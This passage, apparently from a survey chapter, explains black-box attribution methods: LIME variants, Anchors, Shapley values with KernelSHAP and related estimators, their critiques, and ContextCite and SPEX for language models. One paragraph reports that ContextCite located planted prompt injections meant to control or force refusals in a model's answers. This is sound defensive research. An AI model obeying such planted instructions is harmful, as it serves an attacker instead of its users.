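The most important feature differed between the two in 90% of comparisons. LIME ignores correlations, but something else in how it draws its values is more likely to be the cause. Shuffling every column also ignores correlations, yet the detector flagged only 4.8% of the shuffled rows, and shuffling changed the surrogate's weights much less than LIME's sampling did. Because the experiment varied several things at once, its results don't show which one was responsible.

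Joint sampling also has a drawback, because no regression can tell A and C apart if the samples keep them equal, as they are in the loan data. The software's regression slightly penalises large weights, so it would split the 0.4 for income equally and give home ownership a weight of 0.2. LIME can ignore C only because its unrealistic samples include cases where A and C differ.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. If a case is far from the boundary where the black box changes its decision, nearly all samples get the same decision, and a surrogate fitted to them shows little about what would change that decision. ABLE starts with random points around the case and nudges each one just far enough to flip the decision. It then nudges the flipped point back until the decision flips again. This gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary, and a linear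 model fitted to many such pairs follows the boundary closely.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE against LIME and several variants on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the networks and the best stability for 12. However, only one of its four versions treats the network as a black box. The other three find the boundary by following the network's gradients, which requires looking inside the model. ABLE also differs from LIME in describing the nearest place where the decision would change, much like a counterfactual explanation. That place may be a long way from the case being explained.

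### Surrogates that can bend

Other variants replace the straight line. The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples from a ball around the case and fits connected line segments, which can follow a curve. Its errors were lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, and varied less from case to case.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, then convert it into a small neural network that gives the same answers. The network can turn each yes-or-no question into a gradual transition, and further training adjusts all the questions together to match the black box more closely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report consistently higher fidelity than with the usual surrogates on several datasets, but the method requires more computation.

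Flexible surrogates should fit better because they can take more shapes, but it matters more that people can still use the result. A tree with two levels of questions copies the loan model's four scores perfectly and shows that income matters more with a clean record. But it no longer gives a single number for income, and a local tree with twenty gradual questions would itself be a black box. Higher fidelity on LIME's samples also doesn't show that the surrogate matches the model on real cases if many of those samples are unrealistic.

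### Anchors

Even an accurate local explanation can mislead someone who applies it to another case. A reader who has seen "not" get a positive weight in the "not bad" sentence might also expect it to get one in a sentence containing "not good". The weights don't show how far from the original case they still hold.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with an if-then rule. For the "not bad" sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier almost always predicts "positive". Two numbers describe such a rule:

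precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule)

coverage = P(z satisfies the rule)

Here z is a randomly altered input and f gives a decision instead of a score. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 95%, or another threshold the investigator chooses. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the highest coverage.

Suppose the bank lends only to applicants who score at least 0.6. To explain an approval, the investigator tries the rule "steady income", keeps A = 1 and takes the other values from random applicants. Half of them have missed payments and score 0.5, so the rule's precision is 50%. The rule "steady income and no missed payments" has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of applicants. The investigator couldn't tell from LIME's weights of 0.433 and 0.333 that the applicant needed both.

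The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each stage. It can't calculate a rule's precision exactly, so it estimates it from queries. It uses most of the queries on the leading rule and its closest rival, until the estimates show with enough confidence which is better. It accepts a rule only when the precision is above the threshold with 95% confidence. Most explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

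Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students, who had to predict what a model would do with new cases. The students could answer "I don't know", and precision here is the share of their actual predictions that were right. The models predicted income and reoffending, and answered questions about two photographs. These are the results after one explanation:

| Task | Precision, no explanation | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchor | Cases attempted, LIME | Cases attempted, anchor |
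|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Reoffending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First photograph | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students who saw an anchor were rarely wrong and answered faster. On the first photograph, they did slightly worse with LIME's explanation than with none. But they attempted only about half as many cases with anchors as with LIME. On the income task, they predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly with LIME and 43% with an anchor, and they got about 28% wrong with LIME and none wrong with an anchor. Anchors are better when a wrong prediction is worse than an "I don't know". After a second explanation on the income task, however, precision was higher with LIME (89.9%) than with anchors (87.4%).

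Anchors can expose strange behaviour in a form that is hard to misread. For a system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, one anchor was the word "What". The system answered "dog" even when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

The stated precision applies only to the altered inputs that the algorithm generates, so it depends on the fill, just as LIME's weights do. Rules also become unwieldy for borderline cases. The model predicted a 57% probability that one man in the census data earned over $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, because its weights at least show which details pushed the prediction each way.

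## Shapley values: averaging over every combination of inputs

Removing features one at a time counts the 0.2 that the loan applicant's features contribute jointly twice, and adding them one at a time to an empty input leaves it out. Either way, the scores don't add up to the gap of 0.7.

An investigator can make the credits always add up to the whole gap by starting with an empty input, putting the features back one at a time, and crediting each with the resulting change in the score. But the credits then depend on the order. When missing features are set to zero, a steady income (A) adds 0.3 if it goes in before the clean payment record (B) and 0.5 if it goes in after. The solution is to average each feature's credit over every possible order.

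| Order | Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Home ownership (C) adds nothing wherever it comes in the order, so its average is 0.

These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Each player receives the average of what they add to the group, over all the orders in which the players could join.

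Averaging also helps when redundant features mask each other. In the earlier example of a bank that gives 0.9 to anyone with a steady income or a home and 0.2 to everyone else, leave-one-out gave each feature a score of 0 for an applicant who had both. With Shapley values, whichever feature is added first contributes the full 0.7 and the second contributes nothing, so each feature averages 0.35 over the two orders.

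### The formula

Let d be the number of features, and let v(S) be the prediction when the investigator keeps the features in the set S and fills in the rest. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S contains one feature, and 1/3 if S contains both of the others.

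Shapley values are simpler to read when v is written as a sum of separate effects and interactions, as in the loan formula. Fumagalli and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is then its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Income's value is its own 0.3 plus half of the joint 0.2, or 0.4. If an interaction involved three features, each would get a third of it.

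### Three properties and a theorem

An equal share of each interaction sounds fair, but so do other rules. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for this one by listing properties that an explanation should have and proving that only Shapley values have them all. Their name for the approach is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". The theorem covers explanations that consist of a base value plus one score for each feature that is present, a form that includes LIME's. The properties are:

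- **Local accuracy.** The base value and the scores add up to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the original input, such as a word that isn't in the text, gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score doesn't fall.

LIME's explanation of the loan applicant lacks local accuracy, because its formula gives the applicant 0.878 instead of 0.9.

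Consistency rules out some simple alternatives, such as dividing the gap equally among all features that have any effect. Equal division would give income and the payment record 0.35 each. If the bank then lowers the separate effect of a clean record from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.6 and income's score drops to 0.3, even though income affects the loan score exactly as before. Under the same change, income's Shapley value stays at 0.4 and the payment record's falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

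### One applicant, three explanations

The theorem assumes that the investigator has already chosen a fill. Each fill gives a different v, and therefore different Shapley values.

| Fill | Base value | Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Owns a home (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.183 | 0.108 |

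The scores in all three rows have the three properties. With the zero fill, they account for the difference between the applicant's 0.9 and the 0.2 of someone with none of the features. With the other two fills, they account for the difference between the applicant's 0.9 and the average applicant's 0.5.

The bank's formula never uses home ownership, but the conditional fill gives it as much credit as income. C goes in first in two of the six orders and adds 0.2 each time, because it implies a steady income. In one order it goes in after B but before A, and adds 0.25. In the other three, A is already there and C adds nothing. The average is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25) / 6, or about 0.108. The dispute over marginal and conditional fills is also about whether this credit is a mistake.

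A duplicate feature also changes the other features' scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that conditional Shapley values depend on which columns the investigator lists as features. Without C on the list, income scores 0.225 and the payment record 0.175. With C, income drops to 0.108 and the payment record rises to 0.183. Their ranking reverses, although the model's output for every real applicant stays the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results.

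One possible fix is asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. If people buy homes because they have steady incomes, income must come before the home. That leaves three of the six orders, and the scores become 0.217 for income, 0.183 for the payment record and 0 for the home. But the investigator has to know which inputs cause which, and can't learn that by querying the model.

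Investigators can also use this average to divide a model's accuracy among its inputs. According to Kumar and colleagues, statisticians proposed this for linear regression as early as 1987. Suppose again that the bank's scores match the true repayment rates. Compared with giving everyone the average score, knowing A or C (or both) reduces the squared error by 0.04, knowing B reduces it by 0.0225, and knowing all three reduces it by 0.065. The Shapley values are about 0.020 for A, 0.024 for B and 0.020 for C, whereas dropping one column and retraining gave both A and C a score of zero.

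### KernelSHAP

The formula uses v for every possible set of features, so d features require 2^d evaluations. For thirty features, that is over a billion. At a thousand evaluations per second, explaining one prediction would take about twelve days.

Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores at once from a sample of sets. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but with a particular weighting and no penalty for complexity.

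1. Evaluate v for the full input and for the empty one.
2. Pick a random set S of features to keep, fill in the rest, and evaluate v(S).
3. Give S the weight π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows.
5. Fit a base value plus one score per feature to the results, minimising the weighted squared error. The fit must match v exactly at the empty input and at the full input.

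Each evaluation takes one query with a fixed fill and one query per random draw with a marginal fill, so averaging over 100 draws takes 100 queries per set.

The constraint in step 5 comes from the weights. The formula in step 3 divides by zero for the empty and full inputs, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match the model exactly on both. This also guarantees local accuracy.

In the loan model, C can be left out because it adds nothing. The constraints set the base value to 0.2 and make the two remaining scores add up to 0.7. The only other combinations to fit are income alone, which adds 0.3 to the base value, and a clean record alone, which adds 0.2. These have equal weight, so the best fit misses both by the same amount. It gives income a score of 0.4 and a clean record a score of 0.3, each 0.1 too high, and these scores are the Shapley values.

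LIME's usual weights fall as more features are removed. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so a set with one feature counts as much as a set with all but one. Sets with about half the features count least. With ten features, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014.

These weights work because they let each feature's coefficient be computed without the others, unlike in most regressions. The coefficient is a weighted sum of v(S) over the sets that contain the feature, plus a constant that is the same for every feature. Rearranging the Shapley formula gives the same weighted sum, and the constraint on the total fixes the constant. The regression therefore gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every set, and an estimate of them otherwise. Each evaluation helps estimate every feature's score, so KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than methods that estimate each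 score separately.

### Sampling orders and pairing sets

Permutation sampling is a more direct shortcut. The investigator picks a few orders at random, puts the features back one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's credits. Each order takes d + 1 evaluations and gives every feature one credit. Halving the typical error in the averages takes four times as many orders.

Going through each order backwards as well helps a great deal. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact scores if no interaction involves more than two features. In each order, the feature of a pair that is added later gets their whole joint effect, so averaging the two orders gives each feature half. For thirty features, this takes 60 evaluations instead of a billion.

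The condition applies to v, which depends on the fill, so it can fail even when the model's formula has only pairwise interactions. With the conditional fill, the order A, B, C and its reverse give the loan features scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, close but not equal to the true values. An investigator can check for this by trying several orders, each with its reverse. If the scores differ from pair to pair, some interaction involves at least three features.

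Pairing works for KernelSHAP too. Whenever the investigator evaluates a set of features, they also evaluate the complementary set, meaning all the features left out of the first. Musco and Witter (2024) tested this in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, and pairing reduced the squared error of their version of KernelSHAP to roughly a quarter or less at every sample size.

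For years nobody had a general explanation of why pairing helps so much. Fumagalli and colleagues found one while developing PolySHAP, a version of KernelSHAP whose regression includes terms for interactions. They proved that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same scores as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features, as long as there are enough evaluations to fit both. Fitting all those terms for 30 features would take hundreds of evaluations, while KernelSHAP can run with 31.

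PolySHAP therefore improves on paired KernelSHAP only if it includes interactions among three features. In tests on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, including these interactions gave the most accurate scores on several of the smaller problems. The gains were modest on problems with 60 or more features, because 60 features form 34,220 triples and the regression could include only a few of them.

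Pairing doesn't help every estimator. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) study a family of estimators that, unlike standard KernelSHAP, have no systematic error. They prove that pairing reduces the error of these estimators if the product of v(S) and v of the complementary set is positive on average. A model that outputs probabilities meets this condition, but a model whose outputs can be positive or negative may not. For a given accuracy and range of outputs, the number of evaluations their own method needs grows only in proportion to the number of features.

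### Choosing better sets

KernelSHAP's original sampling rule picks sets in proportion to their weights, so it strongly favours very small and very large sets. With thirty features, about a quarter of the draws have either one feature or 29. Musco and Witter replace it with sampling based on leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each data point matters to a regression. They prove that a set's leverage score depends only on its size, so their procedure picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. They also prove that the number of evaluations needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

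Leverage SHAP was tested on models made of decision trees, whose structure allows a fast exact calculation of the true scores for comparison. The table shows the average squared error as a share of the sum of the squared true scores, with ten model evaluations per feature.

| Data | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP software | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
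| Census incomes | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Health survey | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Crime rates | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The software's version already uses pairing and avoids repeating sets, and these two techniques account for most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP on three of the four datasets. An error of 0.0139 is still considerable. Its square root is about 0.12, so the scores are off by roughly 12% of their overall size.

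Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, reduce the error further with a surrogate model. They evaluate v for a sample of sets and train a collection of decision trees to predict v from the features in each set. They can then calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly, without more queries. Because the trees don't copy v perfectly, they also estimate the Shapley values of the difference between v and the trees' predictions, and add these as a correction. This works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. They train the trees on some sets and calculate the correction on others, since trees tend to fit their training data too well.

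They compared methods on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature.

| Method | Average squared error | Approximate error relative to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Trees with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

With very few evaluations, the trees have too little to learn from and the method does worse than KernelSHAP. It also did badly on one of Fumagalli and colleagues' synthetic problems. They caution that the method has an advantage in tests where the black box itself consists of trees, but that can't fully explain its accuracy. When Witter and colleagues explained a neural network on the census data, the method's error was about 30 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

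Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that for many of these methods, the main part of the error depends only on how the method samples sets and which surrogate it uses to approximate v. KernelSHAP's surrogate is its additive formula. Their own method uses a first batch of evaluations to choose both the sampling rule and the surrogate, and they report lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

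Some evaluations take so much compute that even 40 per feature is too many, for instance when each one requires retraining a model. For these cases, *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses the sets one at a time. It uses a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty, and always evaluates the set expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods when only a few evaluations are possible.

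Once an estimator is accurate to within a few percent, the choice of fill affects the scores far more than the remaining error does. In the loan model, changing the fill moved income's score from 0.4 to 0.225 or 0.108, and more evaluations will not reduce these differences.

### Whether the properties fit the question

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the properties are the right ones for explaining a model. Shapley's own proof relied on additivity, the rule that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. This is an odd requirement for an explanation, since people rarely want to explain the sum of two models. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, Shapley values are no longer the only solution, and dividing the score equally among all features that have an effect is also allowed.

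Lundberg and Lee's theorem partly answers this objection because it uses consistency instead of additivity. It is easier to see why someone would want consistency, since few people would accept an explanation in which income becomes less important just because the bank gives less weight to another input.

Even so, the scores can be uninformative. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. With two features valued at 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1. If either value is unknown, the expected prediction is 0, so whichever feature is added last gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.5. This is a reasonable division of credit, since neither value alone changes the expected prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the prediction. Adding 0.1 to the smaller value doubles the prediction, while adding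 0.1 to the larger one raises it by only 1%.

A positive Shapley value can also mislead people about how to change an input. In another of their examples, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. Seeing that an above-average x helped, this person might try to increase it further, but 2 is the model's highest possible prediction, and any change to x would lower it.

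The loan applicant has a similar problem. Income's Shapley value of 0.4 is the average of two changes in the loan score, 0.3 and 0.5, and matches neither. An applicant who wants to know how much losing a steady income would lower the loan score, with everything else the same, needs the leave-one-out result of 0.5. The double counting in leave-one-out matters only to someone who wants the inputs' contributions to add up.

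Li and colleagues say that some applications clearly don't need the scores to add up to the total. Dropping this requirement allows other averages, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other features the same weight. With the conditional fill, the loan features' Banzhaf values are 0.1125, 0.1875 and 0.1125. They add up to 0.4125 instead of 0.4, but the ranking is the same as with Shapley values. An analyst who only wants to know which features to examine first could use either set of values here, but a bank that has to account for every point of a score would need values that add up exactly.

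### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva make the more serious charge that Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter, even when calculated exactly. They look for sets of conditions that guarantee the model's decision, whatever the other features are, and from which no condition can be dropped. Each set is like an anchor with a precision of 100%. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

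To see how the two standards can conflict, suppose a bank has the following rule. It approves applicants with a steady income if they also have a clean payment record or a home. It approves applicants without a steady income only if they have a guarantor. The four features are independent, and half of all applicants have each one. An applicant with a steady income, a clean record, a home and no guarantor is approved. With a marginal fill, the Shapley values are:

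| Feature | Shapley value | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.333 | Yes |
| Clean payment record | 0.083 | Yes |
| Owns a home | 0.083 | Yes |
| No guarantor | −0.125 | No |

An applicant with a steady income is always approved if they also have a clean record or a home. The bank never considers a guarantor for someone with a steady income, yet the lack of a guarantor has a larger score than the clean record or the home. That score comes from the orders in which the guarantor is added before income, when lacking one does make approval less likely.

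In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such reversals can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. They also show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0, which can happen if it raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others. They conclude that the scores can mislead people about what caused a decision.

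The examples are correct, but how damaging they are depends on what the scores are used for. A Shapley value measures how much a feature helps move the prediction from the average to its actual value, and the average applicant in this example has a 50% chance of having a guarantor. Someone who knows nothing else about the applicant should therefore lower their estimate on learning that there is no guarantor. But an explanation that ranked the missing guarantor above the clean record would badly mislead the applicant, because finding a guarantor would not change the prediction. A zero fill would give the guarantor a score of 0 here, but the same conflict can arise with that fill under other rules, so changing the fill is not a general solution.

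*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the averaging itself. In Shapley's games, any group of players can form, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count when explaining a decision. In the bank example, those would be the sets without income. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure that gives credit only to relevant features, and they expect it to be efficient for some kinds of model, such as decision trees.

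It would be much harder to use on a black box. To prove that a set of conditions guarantees a decision, an investigator who can only query the model has to try every combination of values for the remaining features. With two conditions fixed and 28 other yes-or-no features, that is about 268 million queries for a single set. Anchors avoid this exhaustive search by accepting a rule that holds for 95% of sampled inputs, but they lose the guarantee that the definition of relevance depends on.

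## Language models: removing parts of a prompt, a document or a chain of reasoning

The methods in the previous sections need a model that returns a number, such as a loan score. A language model returns text, so the investigator has to choose a number to represent the text and measure how that number changes. The inputs are also larger and can have hundreds or thousands of features, which may be sentences, documents or steps in the model's own reasoning. Every query to a large model takes time and costs money.

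### Turning text into a number

Suppose someone gives a language model a document and a question, and the model writes an answer. The investigator can keep that answer fixed, remove a sentence from the document, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answer without it. Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assign a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

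P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Even if each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is only about 0.005, so researchers usually work with its logarithm. This score takes little computation because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

However, the score depends on exact wording. If the original answer was "six o'clock" and the model would now write "6 pm", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning is the same.

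When a service doesn't return probabilities, an investigator can change the words in a prompt, collect a new answer for each altered prompt, and measure how far it is from the original answer. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* describes gSMILE, which does this for models available only through an online service and fits a linear surrogate to the distances. As in LIME, prompts closer to the original get more weight. Because the surrogate is fitted only to the size of each change, its scores show which words affect the answer but not how the answer changes.

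If the answers fall into a few categories, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question, the investigator can instead run each version of the input many times and compare how often each answer appears. This ignores differences in wording but adds noise. If a model gives a particular answer half the time whether or not the prompt includes a sentence, the answer's frequency will still differ by at least ten percentage points between two batches of 100 runs about one time in six.

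### ContextCite

When a language model answers a question about a document, a reader may want to know which sentences the answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish the sentences that caused a statement from the sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but the misread one caused it. Their method looks for causes:

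1. Split the document into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose at random which sentences to keep, giving each a 50% chance.
3. Delete the others and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suit a linear formula better than a probability does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fit a linear formula to the results with the lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

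This is close to LIME with equal weights for all altered inputs, so the surrogate has to predict the effect of deleting any set of sentences, even one that makes up half the document.

In one example, 32 queries were enough for a document of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. In theory, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For long documents, this means far fewer queries than leave-one-out, which needs one per sentence. The Wikipedia articles in one of the test datasets averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

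Asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-8B named Steven Wilson. The four highest-scoring sentences, with scores from 1.46 to 1.82, included one that named his album, one that gave its release date and one that listed King Crimson among the artists he had worked with. A score of 1.82 means the surrogate estimates that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the original answer by about six.

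Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked random deletions by their effect. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on sentence similarity, attention or gradients. Attention scores, which require access to the model's internals, came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests favor methods that predict the effects of deletions, which ContextCite's surrogate is trained to do.

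They also used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. Depending on the type of attack, the planted text received the highest score in 85% to 99% of cases. In one of the misses, the planted text was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause of the refusal.

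A sentence in the document can support the answer and still get a low score. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the sentence may change nothing. The method can also miss an indirect cause. Suppose the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The investigator keeps the first sentence in place when testing what the second depends on, so the model can work out the age without the document.

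Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder might avoid this, but the placeholder itself may then affect the model's output.

### Two sentences with the same answer

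Suppose a document states in two places that a library closes at six. The model gives the answer "six" a probability of 0.9 if its input contains either sentence and 0.1 if it contains neither. The last two columns show the best-fitting linear surrogate without a lasso penalty.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability | Log-odds | Surrogate's log-odds | Surrogate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
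| Kept | Kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0, which is the masking problem again. The surrogate finds both sentences, giving each a score of 2.2, but it predicts that deleting one would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, when the probability would not change. Its R² is only 0.67. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise that a linear surrogate may fail when information is repeated, and suggest setting aside a few queries to test the surrogate.

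More repetition makes the problem worse. If ten sentences stated the closing time, a random deletion would remove all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average. There would be a 97% chance that none of the 32 queries removed all ten, in which case each sentence would score about zero.

A formula with a joint term fits the example exactly:

log-odds = −2.2 + 4.4x + 4.4y − 4.4xy

Here x and y are each 1 if the corresponding sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. Either sentence adds 4.4 on its own, and when both are present the joint term cancels the second 4.4. An investigator who already knows which two sentences to pair can easily include one such term. But a text of 1,000 words has about 166 million possible groups of three words.

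### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few interactions that matter without trying every combination. In a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually gave positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX found that the two words worked as a pair.

SPEX first rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of features. For the library example, let u and v be 1 if a sentence is present and −1 if it isn't. Then

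log-odds = 1.1 + 1.1u + 1.1v − 1.1uv

This is the same function written as a Fourier transform. For 1,000 words it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and finds the large ones in three stages.

The first stage uses 256 patterns of hidden and visible words. SPEX calculates 256 totals from the model's outputs. Each total is the sum of the terms for a huge number of groups. Because few terms are large, a large total often contains only one large term.

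Next, SPEX works out which group that term belongs to. It repeats the patterns, each time switching a chosen set of words so that hidden words become visible and visible ones hidden. The total changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the switched words. After enough repeats, the sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX chooses the sets of words with an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the group if a few signs are wrong.

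Finally, it performs these steps for three different sets of starting patterns and combines the results. A term it identifies in one set helps it untangle totals in the others.

The number of queries SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 takes about one and a half times as many queries. But it already needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them.

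Kang and colleagues report that SPEX's surrogates predicted the effects of hiding random words or sentences up to 20% better than methods that score features separately. In one example, people had marked three sentences in a 128-sentence text as necessary to answer a question, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important group of three.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain your muscles. The model was asked whether it was true or false that you should not pull the lever, and it answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found four words that together pushed the model towards the wrong answer: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and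 colleagues suggest that the model may have been repeating its answer to the original puzzle. This is a plausible interpretation, but it is based on one example. An investigator could test it by replacing the trolley with something that doesn't appear in the original puzzle.

### ProxySPEX and cheaper searches

Few people would pay for 20,000 queries to explain one answer. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of features has a large joint term, its smaller subgroups usually have large terms too. In tests on movie reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by dropping one feature from such a group also had terms among the largest. The library example has this property, because each sentence has its own term in addition to the joint term.

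Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns because each question in a tree depends on the answers to earlier ones. ProxySPEX hides random sets of features, queries the language model and trains boosted trees as a surrogate to predict its outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier terms without more queries and keeps the largest as the explanation, so nobody has to read the trees themselves. About 200 terms matched the fidelity of the full set.

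Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful to the model than the lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving with more queries after the lasso had stopped. But ProxySPEX still used 1,792 to 7,168 queries for an input of 128 sentences. It can also fail when a group matters but its subgroups don't, and interactions are harder to read than a list of single scores.

The advantage is smaller if the investigator only wants Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues report that ProxySPEX estimates them more accurately than KernelSHAP when there are fewer than about five evaluations per feature, and about equally well when there are more. For 128 sentences, that threshold is about 640 evaluations, so ProxySPEX is more accurate for the number of evaluations that most people could run on a large model.

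A reader who wants to trace a statement to its source will usually do better with ContextCite's 32 queries and a check of how well the surrogate fits. Searches that need more queries make sense when the fit is poor, or when the reader wants to know how pieces of information combine.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The model might have reached the same answer without some or all of this text, even though it looks like an explanation. An investigator can test this by treating the written steps as features, removing some or all of them, and checking whether the answer changes.

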